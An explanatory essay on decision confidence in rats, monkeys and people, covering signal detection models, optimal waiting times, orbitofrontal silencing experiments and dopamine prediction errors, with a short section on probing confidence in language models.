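# How animals use neural confidence signals, and whether language models must use theirs

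## What a confidence signal is and how it is measured in animals

A rat pokes its nose into a port, smells a mixture of two odors, and goes to one of two other ports depending on which odor seems stronger. If it chose correctly, a drop of water usually arrives there after half a second to eight seconds. If it chose wrongly, no water comes and nothing signals the mistake. While it waits, the rat therefore has to decide whether to stay or give up and start another trial. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) uses this design because the best waiting time depends on how likely the rat is to have chosen correctly. The rat should wait longer after an obvious mixture than after one where its choice was close to a guess.

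Neuroscientists define decision confidence as the probability that a choice already made is correct, given the evidence the chooser had. This is written P(correct | evidence, choice), where the bar means "given". *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence* (Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, 2016) defines it the same way, as a Bayesian posterior probability, which is the probability after taking the evidence into account. A confidence signal is a state of a brain or an artificial network that varies with this quantity. Researchers have recorded such signals in rats, monkeys and people, and animals appear to use them for purposes such as waiting, learning from outcomes and looking for more information. Language models, the text-generating networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, also have internal states from which an observer can estimate whether an answer is right. How closely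 those states resemble an animal's confidence may depend on whether anything inside the model uses them.

### Computing confidence from a noisy reading

Lak and colleagues modeled the rat's choice with signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of judgments based on noisy evidence. Let m be the percentage of odor A in the mixture, and let A be the correct answer whenever m is above a boundary b of 50 percent. The rat has no direct access to m. It has an internal reading, m′, which is the true percentage plus noise:

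m′ = m + ξ

The noise ξ follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, and it includes variation in both the odor and the rat's nervous system. The rat chooses A if m′ is above 50 and B if it is below.

To get confidence, run the inference backwards. Suppose every mixture is equally likely before the sniff. Then, once the rat has its reading, the plausible values of the true mixture form a bell curve centered on m′, again with standard deviation σ. The choice is correct if the true mixture lies on the same side of the boundary as the reading. Confidence is therefore the share of the bell curve on that side, which works out to

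C = ½ [1 + erf( |m′ − b| / (σ√2) )]

The error function, erf, converts distances into areas under a bell curve and rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows from 0. A reading exactly on the boundary gives C = ½, or chance. C approaches 1 as the reading's distance from the boundary, measured in units of σ, increases.

From the rats' choices, Lak and colleagues estimated σ at about 18 percentage points. Suppose a rat gets a mixture that is 56 percent A on three trials. On the first, noise adds 3 points, so the reading is 59, half a standard deviation above the boundary, and C is 0.69. On the second, noise adds 21 points, so the reading is 77 and C is 0.93. On the third, noise subtracts 15 points, so the reading is 41. The rat goes to the wrong port, and its confidence is 0.69, the same as on the first trial, when it chose correctly. An experimenter who knew only the mixture would predict 63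 percent accuracy on all three trials, because that is how often the reading lands above 50. The rat's confidence instead depends on the reading it got on each trial, which the experimenter doesn't know.

The formula assumes that all mixtures are equally likely, but the experiment used only seven, from 20 to 80 percent. For the even mixture, the computer picked the rewarded port at random. If the seven came up equally often and the rat had learned this, the exact values for readings of 59 and 77 would be 0.62 and 0.83. The two trials would still rank in the same order, and a comparison of waiting times depends mostly on that order.

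A bigger limitation is that C can never fall below one half. A single reading fixes both the choice and the confidence, so the model rat never thinks it has probably just made a mistake, as people sometimes do. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes an experiment in which people moved a handle toward a left or right target to report the direction of moving dots. The dots vanished as soon as the handle began to move, yet on some trials people changed direction partway and went to the other target. They switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Evidence already in the nervous system was evidently still affecting them after they had committed to a choice. The definition of confidence can account for this if "evidence" includes whatever has arrived by the time the animal uses its estimate, but the simple formula cannot.

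### Certainty, expected reward and the feeling of being sure

Confidence is different from certainty. Certainty is about a quantity in the world, such as the makeup of an odor or the direction of a moving object. A brain can have it without choosing anything, and needs a separate estimate of it for each quantity. Confidence exists only in relation to a choice, though the animal may not have acted on that choice yet. In the worked example, the bell curve of plausible mixtures is 18 points wide after both a reading of 59 and a reading of 77, so the rat is equally certain about the percentage of odor A on both trials. Its confidence, however, is 0.69 after the first reading and 0.93 after the second.

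With four ports instead of two, the rat's beliefs about where the water is would consist of four probabilities, and its confidence would be the probability for the port it picked. It would need only that number to decide how long to wait there. It would need the other three again only if it got another sniff and a chance to switch ports.

Expected reward is confidence multiplied by the value of the reward. Doubling the drop of water doubles the expected reward but doesn't change the probability that the animal chose correctly. In the odor task the drop is always the same size, so confidence and expected reward rise and fall together, and a neuron that tracks one will also appear to track the other. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that varies the reward as well as the difficulty.

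The definition does not guarantee that the feeling of being sure, or the verbal report of that feeling, matches the probability. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, tested this by collecting confidence reports from people. An earlier dissertation, *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence* (Sanders, 2013), found that people's ratings on a five-point scale followed the patterns that the statistical definition predicts. When the same people could also wait for a reward, the time they waited correlated strongly with the ratings they gave afterwards. This is some of the better evidence that waiting time measures what people mean by confidence, at least in humans.

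Confidence reports can be inaccurate. Sanders notes that on general-knowledge questions, people tend to be overconfident about hard items and underconfident about easy ones. The agreement between estimated probabilities and actual success rates is usually called calibration. An animal with poor calibration still has a confidence signal, but the signal is inaccurate.

### Measuring confidence without words

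The oldest approach lets the animal decline a test. Crystal (2019) describes a version for rats. The rat hears a noise and must judge whether it was short or long. It can then take a two-lever test, where the correct lever yields six food pellets and the wrong one yields nothing, or decline the test and collect a guaranteed three. On some trials the rat cannot decline and has to take the test. Researchers look for two results. The animal should decline more often when the judgment is hard, and it should be more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it could not decline.

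Both results could come from an animal that consults its confidence, but they have other possible explanations. Answering after noises of middling length has rarely been well rewarded in the past, and declining is always rewarded, so a rat could learn to decline after a middling noise as a habit. Models that contain only familiar principles of learning, with no estimate of confidence, reproduce both results in most tasks of this kind. A rat might also take the safe option because it was distracted during the noise or had lost interest in working. Its answers on the remaining tests would then come from its attentive moments and be more accurate. Because a declined trial contains no answer, the experimenter can never check whether the rat would have been wrong.

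In the task that Crystal describes, a rat pressing levers at random earns three pellets on average, the same number it gets for declining. A rat that cared only about the number of pellets would therefore never have a reason to decline. When a rat does decline, its choice reflects its preference for a sure reward over a gamble as well as its confidence.

In an experiment on monkeys, silencing the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain with links to visual cortex, made the monkeys opt out more often but left their visual judgments intact. The monkeys may have lost confidence, but they could equally have become less attentive, as Lak and colleagues argue, or less willing to take risks.

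Better designs leave fewer possible explanations for an animal's behavior. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) had two monkeys judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared after the dots, offering a small but certain amount of juice. The monkeys chose it most often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on trials where it wasn't offered. Fetsch and colleagues cite this result and earlier quantitative analyses to rule out lapses of attention. The accuracy result alone seems too weak to rule them out, because a monkey that took the sure juice when it missed the dots would also be more accurate on the remaining trials.

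Their main experiment is more persuasive. They used light to silence small clusters of neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion, choosing clusters tuned to a single direction. When the silencing was strong, the monkeys' choices shifted away from that direction by about 2 percentage points of motion strength, and the motion strength at which they most often took the sure juice shifted the same way by about 3. General inattention should make the monkeys take the sure juice more often at every motion strength, but there is no obvious reason it would shift the strength at which they took it most often.

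Another approach is to have the animal make a choice and then bet on it, so that every trial yields both an answer and a measure of confidence in it. But bets also reflect how the bettor weighs gains against losses, as Fleming and Dolan (2010) point out in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. Someone who is 70 percent sure, and who minds losing a dollar three times as much as they enjoy winning one, will turn down an even-money bet that would profit them on average. Offering only two bet sizes also loses detail, since confidence of 0.75 and of 0.95 may both lead to the larger bet.

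An animal that waits for a delayed reward after making a choice is betting its time that the choice was correct. Each trial gives both a choice and a graded measure of confidence, which is why Kepecs and Mainen (2012), in *A computational framework for the study of confidence*, judge continuous wagers after a decision to be the best measure available. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* used the method with monkeys, which had to keep a hand on the chosen picture until the water came. How long an animal waits also depends on when it expects the reward and on what it could be earning elsewhere, so the experimenter has to hold those factors steady or model them.

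None of these methods shows that an animal knows it is unsure. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) review two decades of work on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. They report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the primate results, supported in part by experiments that delayed feedback or moved trained animals to new tasks. But they also stress that being uncertain is different from knowing that one is uncertain. A rat could leave the port early because some quantity in its brain is low, without representing itself as uncertain.

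### Decoding a signal versus using it

Researchers identify confidence neurons by how their activity varies with difficulty on correct and error trials. Typically, the easier the stimulus, the more active these neurons are on correct trials and the less active they are on error trials. However, *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) shows that properly computed confidence need not follow this pattern if the animal can also perceive how hard the stimulus is.

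Finding such neurons shows that confidence is decodable, meaning that an outside observer with a statistical model can recover it from the recorded activity. It doesn't show that the animal recovers it too. Everything an animal knows about a visual stimulus passes through its retina, so a sufficiently elaborate decoder could estimate visual confidence from the retina alone, though few people would say that the retina computes confidence. One remedy is to count only what a simple decoder can recover, such as a weighted sum of firing rates, because other neurons could plausibly compute the same sum. A signal that passes this test is in a convenient form, but the brain may still not use it. A consumer of the signal is a process that reads it and changes what the animal does or learns as a result. The direct way to look for a consumer is to interfere with brain activity. Lak and colleagues silenced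 the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that carries predictions about outcomes, and found that waiting times tracked accuracy less well while the odor choices stayed as good as before.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal activity, roughly comparable to the firing rates of neurons. Each layer computes its lists using the model's weights, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed while the model answers. The model then uses the last layer's activity to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

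Those output probabilities differ from decision confidence because a model can split probability between different wordings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the next token and "The" most of the rest, because it could also answer "The capital is Paris." To look for something closer to confidence in the answer, researchers can train a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is correct. The probe is not part of the model, so its success shows only that the information can be decoded. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers must change the activity and see whether the behavior changes. One way to do this is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activity at some layer.

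## How long animals wait for an uncertain reward

In the odor task, most delays before the water comes are short. Lak and colleagues drew them from an exponential distribution with a time constant, τ, of 1.5 seconds, limited to between 0.5 and 8 seconds. The rat has to keep its snout in the port throughout the delay, and an infrared beam detects when it leaves.

When water arrives, the experimenter learns only that the rat was willing to wait at least that long. Lak and colleagues therefore withheld the water on 10 to 15 percent of correct trials, never twice in a row. On those trials, and after every error, the waiting time is how long the rat stays before giving up.

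Because the delays follow an exponential distribution, if the choice was correct and the water hasn't come yet, it is just as likely to come in the next tenth of a second after four seconds as after one. (This ignores the 8-second maximum, which few delays would reach.) The rat can therefore learn only one thing from a port that stays dry, which is that it may have picked the wrong one.

### The best time to leave

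Let C be the rat's confidence when it arrives, and start the clock at the earliest moment when water could come. The port can still be dry at time t because the choice was wrong, which has probability 1 − C, or because the choice was right and the water is late, which has probability C multiplied by e^(−t/τ). Adding these gives

P(dry at t) = 1 − C + C e^(−t/τ)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the choice was correct, given a dry port, is the share of this total that comes from late water:

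C(t) = C e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−t/τ))

The same result is simpler when written as odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

C(t) / (1 − C(t)) = [C / (1 − C)] · e^(−t/τ)

With τ at 1.5 seconds, the odds halve roughly every second that the port stays dry.

If the choice was correct, water comes at a rate of 1/τ. The rat isn't sure that it was correct, so the rate it can expect from staying is C(t)/τ. By staying, it gives up what it could earn by starting new trials. Call that average rate κ. The rat should stay while C(t)/τ is above κ and leave when the two are equal. It has no reason to hold on any longer, because C(t) only ever falls. The rat therefore leaves when C(t) = κτ. Putting this into the odds equation and solving for t gives the best waiting time:

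WT = τ ln[ (C/(1 − C)) · ((1 − κτ)/κτ) ]

Suppose κτ is 0.2, which means the rat could earn a drop every 7.5 seconds elsewhere. It should then leave once its confidence falls to 0.2, or odds of 0.25. If it arrives with a confidence of 0.6, its odds start at 1.5 and must fall by a factor of 6, which takes 2.7 seconds. With a confidence of 0.9, its odds start at 9 and take 5.4 seconds to fall by the required factor of 36. Even a rat that is guessing, with a confidence of 0.5, should stay for 2.1 seconds.

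Lak and colleagues simplify by using C as the probability of reward. If the experimenter withholds water on one correct trial in eight, a confidence of 0.9 means only a 0.79 chance of water, and the best wait falls from 5.4 to 4.0 seconds. The formula also leaves out the 8-second limit. At a confidence of 0.99 it gives a wait of 9 seconds, although staying past the limit is pointless. Real rats sometimes stayed for as long as 15 seconds, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Neither simplification changes the central prediction that a more confident rat should wait longer.

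It helps to split the formula into two parts:

WT = τ ln[C/(1 − C)] + τ ln[(1 − κτ)/κτ]

The part containing C changes from trial to trial with the rat's confidence. The part containing κ is the same on every trial and reflects how much the rat loses by waiting. Anything that makes a rat generally less patient should therefore shorten all its waits by the same amount, leaving the difference in waiting time between confident and unconfident trials unchanged. This prediction is useful for interpreting experiments that silence parts of the brain.

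A rat can behave this way without calculating a logarithm. Boyd-Meredith, Brody and Piet (2022), in *Confidence-guided waiting as an evidence accumulation process*, propose a model in which the rat's choice sets its starting confidence and each moment without reward counts as evidence that no reward is coming. Its confidence drifts down until waiting is worth no more than a new trial, and then it gives up. They fitted the model to data from rats that had judged sounds and found that some had learned the best rate of drift and others had not.

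### What the rats did

Lak and colleagues trained ten rats for six to eight weeks and collected about 68,000 trials. For each rat, they estimated the noise σ from its odor choices, then picked the κ that best reproduced its overall spread of waiting times. They assumed that rats judge elapsed time with an error of about 30 percent. The fit didn't use data on which waits had followed correct choices, so they could test the model on the relation between waiting and correctness.

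The model predicted the rats' behavior well. Accuracy rose from about chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. For mixtures of intermediate difficulty, all ten rats were more accurate on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones. When the mixture was easier, the rats waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors.

Noise explains that last result. For a rat to get an 80 percent mixture wrong, noise must push its internal reading down by more than 30 points, and readings that far off usually land just past the boundary. With σ at 18, they land about 7 points past it on average, compared with about 12 points when a rat gets a 56 percent mixture wrong. Errors on easy mixtures therefore come with less confidence than errors on hard ones.

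Seven of the ten rats also waited slightly longer after a correct trial than after an error, and five waited longer if their previous wait had been long. A rat would show both effects if it kept updating its estimate of when water tends to arrive. They changed how long the rats waited, but not how waiting times related to confidence. In later experiments of the same kind, Ott (2021) found that rats invested their time close to optimally (*Orbitofrontalkortex-Netzwerke verantwortlich für Entscheidungssicherheit*, a report on a project about the circuits behind confidence).

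Rats can also use their confidence in a memory to decide how long to wait. In *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions*, Joo, Liang and colleagues (2021) put four rats on a branching track with six ports. On each trial two ports lit up, and the correct choice was the one the rat had visited less recently. After choosing, the rat decided how long to stay at the port. A wrong choice brought no reward, while the reward for a correct choice grew with the time spent, from about 60 microliters for the shortest stay to about 300 for ten seconds.

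The rats chose correctly about 80 percent of the time and waited an average of 1.45 seconds longer when they were right. Quick choices tend to be correct, so an animal could wait longer after them without consulting its memory, but the speed of the choice explained less than 10 percent of the variation in waiting. Joo and colleagues also built a model in which the remembered age of a visit becomes less precise over time, and confidence is the difference between the two remembered ages. They fitted it only to the rats' choices, and it then predicted their waits fairly accurately. The four rats came from an initial group of 30 and were selected partly by a screening test, so the experiment shows that rats can do this but provides little evidence of how many would.

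### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

To test whether the rats need the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) for this behavior, Lak and colleagues implanted thin tubes aimed at it in nine of their rats. On alternate testing days they infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. On the other days the rats got saline or nothing. When the researchers later examined the brains, they found that the tubes had reached the right part of OFC in only four rats, and the main results come from those four.

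With OFC silenced, the four rats identified odors as well as before, and the group's average waiting time didn't change. But waiting time became a much weaker indicator of whether a choice was correct, and this decline appeared in all four rats. On average, they waited less than before after correct choices and longer than before after errors.

A general loss of patience would shorten waits after both correct and wrong choices. In the worked example, if silencing OFC made the rats less patient and raised κτ from 0.2 to 0.3, the best wait would drop from 2.7 to 1.9 seconds at a confidence of 0.6, and from 5.4 to 4.6 seconds at 0.9. Both waits get shorter by 0.8 seconds, so the gap between them stays the same. Impatience therefore can't explain why the rats waited longer after errors when OFC was silenced, and neither can a weaker expectation of reward across the board. If the rats had merely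 become worse at judging time, their waits would have become more variable, but there is no obvious reason why the average waits for correct and wrong choices would have converged.

In two of the five rats with misplaced tubes, the drug reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and the rats became worse at identifying the odors. In the other three, the drug missed the relevant part of OFC, and neither their choices nor their pattern of waiting changed. The effect on waiting therefore seems to depend on where the drug goes.

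The four rats averaged almost 2,800 trials each under muscimol, and the link between waiting and correctness weakened in every one, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Four rats are too few to estimate how large the effect is in rats generally. They also provide stronger evidence that this link weakened than that other behavior stayed the same. Average waiting time changed in one rat and odor sampling time changed in two, and a small effect on patience could easily have gone unnoticed.

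Silencing OFC could also have disrupted the link between confidence and waiting in several ways. It could have damaged the estimate of confidence, blocked that estimate from reaching whatever controls waiting, or impaired the conversion of a probability into a length of time. In all three cases, the rats would still choose accurately, but their waiting times would no longer match their confidence as well.

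### Neurons that predict the wait

Lak and colleagues had reason to look at OFC because the same laboratory had published recordings in 2008 in which many single neurons in rat OFC fired as a model of confidence predicted. Those rats could abandon a trial and start again, which gave only a yes-or-no measure of their confidence. In a version of the task with delayed rewards, the rats were willing to wait longer when the model predicted higher confidence.

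A given mixture has the same average payoff whether the rat is about to be right or wrong, but these neurons responded differently in the two cases, so learning how often each odor pays off can't fully explain their activity. It is harder to rule out that the rat learned how often each *internal reading* pays off. With enough experience, the stored payoff for a reading of 59 would equal the confidence that the formula assigns to that reading, and the rat would never have to calculate anything.

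Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, provide some evidence against this. They had rats make choices based on odors or on sounds, and found single OFC neurons that signaled confidence in both cases. A stored list of payoffs for odors would not help with sounds. The rat could have two lists feeding the same neurons, but those neurons would still signal something more general than the value of a particular smell.

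The activity that Masset and colleagues recorded predicted how long a rat would wait on the current trial and how the rat would adjust its choice strategy on later trials. This makes it more plausible that the brain uses the signal for several purposes. The evidence is still only a correlation, because the recordings would look the same if the neurons were receiving a copy of a signal that influences behavior by some other route.

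Ott found other OFC neurons that were active at different points in the wait. Many signaled confidence immediately after the choice, one group's activity ramped up during the wait and predicted how long it would last, and others fired sharply just before the rat left. He then identified inhibitory neurons containing the protein parvalbumin by making them respond to light. These neurons mostly affect others nearby, and many became active just as the rat gave up. These groups look like the stages of a process that starts with confidence and ends with leaving. But firing at the moment of departure could be a consequence of the decision to leave, and silencing all of OFC for a session can't test the stages separately.

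### Confidence and patience in other brain regions

Because the waiting formula has two parts, it should be possible to disturb patience and confidence separately. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, came close to doing this. Their rats saw a striped patch in visual noise and touched one side of a screen if the stripes were horizontal and the other if they were vertical. A correct choice was rewarded 70 percent of the time after a variable delay, and the rat could leave at any time to start again. Stolyarova and colleagues had given neurons an engineered receptor in either the anterior cingulate cortex (a region toward the front of the brain, near the midline) or the basolateral amygdala (a deeper structure involved in learning about rewards). A drug targeting the receptor then silenced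 those neurons for a session.

Silencing the amygdala shortened waits by an average of 4.6 seconds, about equally for clear and faint stripes, as a loss of patience would. Normally the rats waited about 1.9 seconds longer for each step up in the clarity of the stripes. Silencing the cingulate cortex removed this effect and lengthened waits by an average of 3.5 seconds. Accuracy stayed the same in both cases.

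The amygdala result strengthens the interpretation of the OFC experiment, because it shows a real change in patience producing the uniform shift that was missing from the OFC data. The cingulate result is harder to interpret because waits became longer as well as less informative, so that region may contribute to both patience and confidence. The cingulate result also means that OFC isn't the only frontal region a rat needs to match its waiting to the evidence.

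In the visual task, Stolyarova's rats waited longer when the stripes were clearer, even after errors. In the odor task, rats that had made an error waited less when the odor was clearer. One explanation is that, as Rausch and Zehetleitner suggested, an animal may be able to perceive how clear a stimulus is as well as what it is. A rat that saw a sharp image would then have some reason to trust its choice even when the choice was wrong. If so, both patterns are compatible with confidence, and neither can serve as a universal test for it.

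### Reward expectation, sunk costs and serotonin

How long an animal waits might reflect only how much reward it expects. *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* supports this view and treats waiting time as a direct reflection of reward expectancy. Both species waited longer after choosing an option that was rewarded more often. Their expectations came from experience with the options.

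In the odor task, rats waited longer after correct choices than after errors on the same mixture, although nothing since the choice had told them which was which. Experience with the options can't explain this difference, so their expectation of reward must have drawn on the evidence they had on that particular trial. Lak and colleagues reply, roughly, that other things also affect the expectation of reward, but a rat can't compute it accurately without confidence. This seems right, but it leaves open whether OFC carries confidence itself or only predicted value (the expected reward), because the two rise and fall together when the reward is always the same size.

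Another worry is that having already waited may make an animal keep waiting. People often stick with a bad investment because of what they have already put into it, which is called the sunk cost fallacy. Sweis, Abram and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans*, reported it in all three species. According to a newspaper account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mice treat sunk costs as real* (2018), the rodents waited for flavored pellets and the people for entertaining videos, and the more time they had already spent, the less likely they were to quit. If rats in the odor task behave like this, a long wait might be partly due to their reluctance to waste the first few seconds.

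Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that the finding is a statistical illusion caused by attrition. Suppose that on half of all trials an animal strongly wants the reward and has a 10 percent chance of quitting in any given second. On the other half it cares less, and the chance is 40 percent. The average chance of quitting is 25 percent at the start. After five seconds, the animal has quit most of the trials on which it cares less, and the average among the remaining trials is about 13 percent. Waiting seems to have made the animal more committed, but its chance of quitting did not change during any trial.

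This shows that the pattern alone can't establish a sunk cost effect. Animals may still have the bias, and members of the original team have published a response. The dispute matters little for the study of confidence, because a rat that has waited three seconds after a correct choice has spent exactly as much time as one that has waited three seconds after an error. Sunk costs could widen an existing difference between correct and error trials, but they couldn't create one.

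Serotonin also affects how long animals wait. In *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2020) used light to release serotonin in particular regions of the mouse brain while the mice waited for food. The mice had no difficult judgment to make. Food came on 75 percent of trials, and the researchers measured how long the mice waited on the rest.

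Releasing serotonin in OFC made the mice wait longer under every schedule of delays. When the food always took six seconds, the average wait rose from 10.7 to 12.0 seconds. When it took two, six or ten seconds at random, the wait rose from 13.8 to 16.7 seconds. In the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), another frontal region, serotonin lengthened waits only when the timing was unpredictable. In the nucleus accumbens, a deeper region involved in motivation, it had no effect. The experiment used five mice for each region.

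An animal's waiting time can therefore change even when its evidence has not, so a single long wait may not indicate high confidence. Miyazaki and colleagues model serotonin's effect as an increase in the mouse's prior probability of reward, the probability it assigns before the waiting begins. If serotonin multiplied a rat's odds of reward by the same factor on every trial, the waiting formula would add the same number of seconds to every wait, about one second if the odds doubled. Differences in serotonin between trials would then make waiting time a noisier measure of confidence, but they wouldn't explain why rats wait longer when they are right. This kind of effect also wouldn't explain why silencing the OFC moved waits after correct choices and errors in opposite directions.

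### Does OFC compute confidence or receive it?

Lak and colleagues could not tell whether the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) computes confidence itself or receives it from elsewhere. They thought it more likely that the regions that make a perceptual decision compute confidence along with the choice, then send it to OFC. This would avoid repeating work, since the same internal reading determines both the choice and the confidence.

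There is good evidence that brain regions that make decisions also represent confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys that were judging the direction of moving dots. Neurons there accumulate evidence for a choice. Shortly before the monkey reported its decision, these neurons also carried information about whether the decision was correct. At least in monkeys, then, there is a confidence signal that could be relayed to OFC, although the finding doesn't show that such a relay exists.

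Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco (2010), in *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain*, found no decision-related effects in OFC, which instead represented the value of rewards on a continuous scale. This result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that confidence originates in OFC. It conflicts less with the rat recordings than it may seem to, because the study used brain imaging, which averages over huge numbers of neurons and can miss a signal that only some of them carry.

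Alternatively, OFC may have a broader job that includes confidence-based waiting. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) trained mice to listen to a stream of beeps and lick a spout once it changed into a continuous tone. Licking too early led to a seven-second timeout. Before the change, each fifth of a second had some probability of containing a beep, and several beeps in a row sounded just like the continuous tone. Three in a row, which made 0.6 seconds of unbroken sound, occurred by chance less than 1 percent of the time when that probability was 0.2, but 51 percent of the time when it was 0.8. The same sound was therefore a reliable sign of the change in the first case but a very weak one in the second.

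The 15 mice in the main experiment waited longer when the cue was less reliable, and they began to adjust within two trials of a change in probability. Marmur and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) in eight mice. The typical moment of licking stopped shifting with the cue's reliability, and the more ambiguous the cue, the more often the mice licked in a way that seemed unrelated to the sound. They did best when there were no misleading beeps.

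The mice waited before choosing, in order to gather evidence, so their waiting time doesn't measure confidence in a completed choice. They waited longer when they were in doubt, whereas animals in the odor task wait longer when they are confident. A region that simply made animals wait in proportion to their confidence would not be much use in both tasks. OFC more plausibly helps an animal adjust its timing to something it has to infer, such as whether its last choice was correct or how far it can trust a sound.

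The experiment's limits make this only a suggestion. With OFC silenced, the mice also responded less overall and became more erratic, so the disruption was wider than in the rats. The drug may also have spread to neighboring tissue. Marmur and colleagues acknowledge that the mice may have failed to represent how reliable the cue was, to use that information, or to stick to a consistent strategy.

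One possible target of OFC's confidence signal is the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region that receives input from OFC and helps select actions. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed activity in both regions to make economic choices, and that the relevant activity in the two was strikingly similar. But the rats were weighing offers rather than waiting for the outcome of an uncertain judgment. To find out whether the same pathway determines when a rat gives up, researchers would have to interrupt it during the wait.

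## How confidence changes dopamine prediction errors

When the wait ends, the animal has either received water or not, and it can compare this outcome with what it expected. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted. It is positive when the outcome is better than expected, negative when it is worse, and zero when the prediction was exactly right. In reinforcement learning, the theory of how animals and machines learn from rewards, the size of this error determines how much the next prediction should change.

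Certain midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fire much as if they were computing this quantity. They lie mostly in two neighboring areas, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra, and their fibers run to the striatum, the frontal cortex and other regions. An unexpected drop of juice makes them fire in a short burst. After an animal has learned that a tone predicts the juice, they fire the burst at the tone instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, they briefly fire less than usual.

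Liebana, Fritsche and Lak (2024) point out in *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions* that most of the experiments behind this account used cues that an animal could easily tell apart, or no cues at all. The animal only had to learn what each option was worth. A rat in the odor task can know exactly what a correct choice is worth and still be unsure whether it has chosen correctly, so a good prediction of reward has to take its confidence into account.

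### The prediction error when perception is uncertain

Let p be the animal's decision confidence (the C of the waiting formulas) and let V be the value it has learned to expect from a correct choice. Its predicted value is

Q = p · V

and when it receives a reward r, the prediction error is

δ = r − Q = r − pV

Suppose a correct choice earns r = 1 and the animal has learned a value of V = 0.8. After an easy choice, with a confidence of 0.95, it predicts 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the reward produces an error of 0.24. After a hard choice, with a confidence of 0.6, it predicts 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the same reward produces an error of 0.52. The error is more than twice as large after the hard choice, even though the reward and its learned value are the same. If the choice is wrong and earns nothing, the error is −0.76 after the easy choice and −0.48 after the hard one.

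Practice doesn't remove this effect. Suppose V has reached 1, so the animal has nothing left to learn about what a correct choice is worth. A reward still produces a prediction error of 0.05 after the easy choice and 0.4 after the hard one. If the animal is well calibrated, it gets 60 percent of such hard trials right. Its prediction errors on them average 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0, although no single trial has an error of zero. Liebana and colleagues therefore expect prediction errors to vary with confidence even in fully trained animals, as long as the evidence stays ambiguous.

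As with waiting, the brain could predict reward from a stored average payoff for each stimulus instead of from confidence. The prediction for a given stimulus would then be the same whether the animal was about to be right or wrong. If the brain uses confidence, the prediction should be lower before errors than before correct choices, and it should be higher for easier stimuli on correct trials but not on errors. When a reward arrives, the dopamine response should instead be largest after the hardest stimuli.

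In temporal-difference learning, a version of the theory that computes an error at every moment, an error arises whenever the expected reward changes. An easy stimulus produces a positive error because the animal now expects more reward than it did before the trial began. That error equals Q minus the earlier expectation, which can't depend on a stimulus that hasn't appeared yet, so the error rises and falls with Q. A neuron whose response to a stimulus tracks Q could therefore be signaling either the prediction or the error that the new prediction creates, and recordings alone can't distinguish the two.

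### Dopamine in monkeys making difficult judgments

In 2010, Nomoto and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017) later compared the neurons' responses with a reinforcement learning model that included an estimate of confidence, in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*. While the dots were on the screen, the neurons fired more when a larger share of the dots moved together, which made the direction easier to judge. When the reward came, the neurons fired less after these easier stimuli, as the formula for δ predicts.

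The neurons' activity differed between trials with the same average payoff, in a way that predicted whether the monkey would get that trial right. A stored average payoff could explain both responses, and stimulus strength could explain the response to the dots, but a stored average can't explain this difference between trials. When the researchers varied the size of the reward, the activity reflected both the size of the coming reward and the monkey's confidence of getting it, as a product of p and V should, at least for the population as a whole. According to Liebana and colleagues, some neurons in this task mostly tracked uncertainty about the decision, while others tracked the expected size of the reward.

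The dopamine response already depended on confidence before the monkey began to move its eyes toward its answer. Lak and colleagues raised the possibility that dopamine arrives early enough that it could affect the choice.

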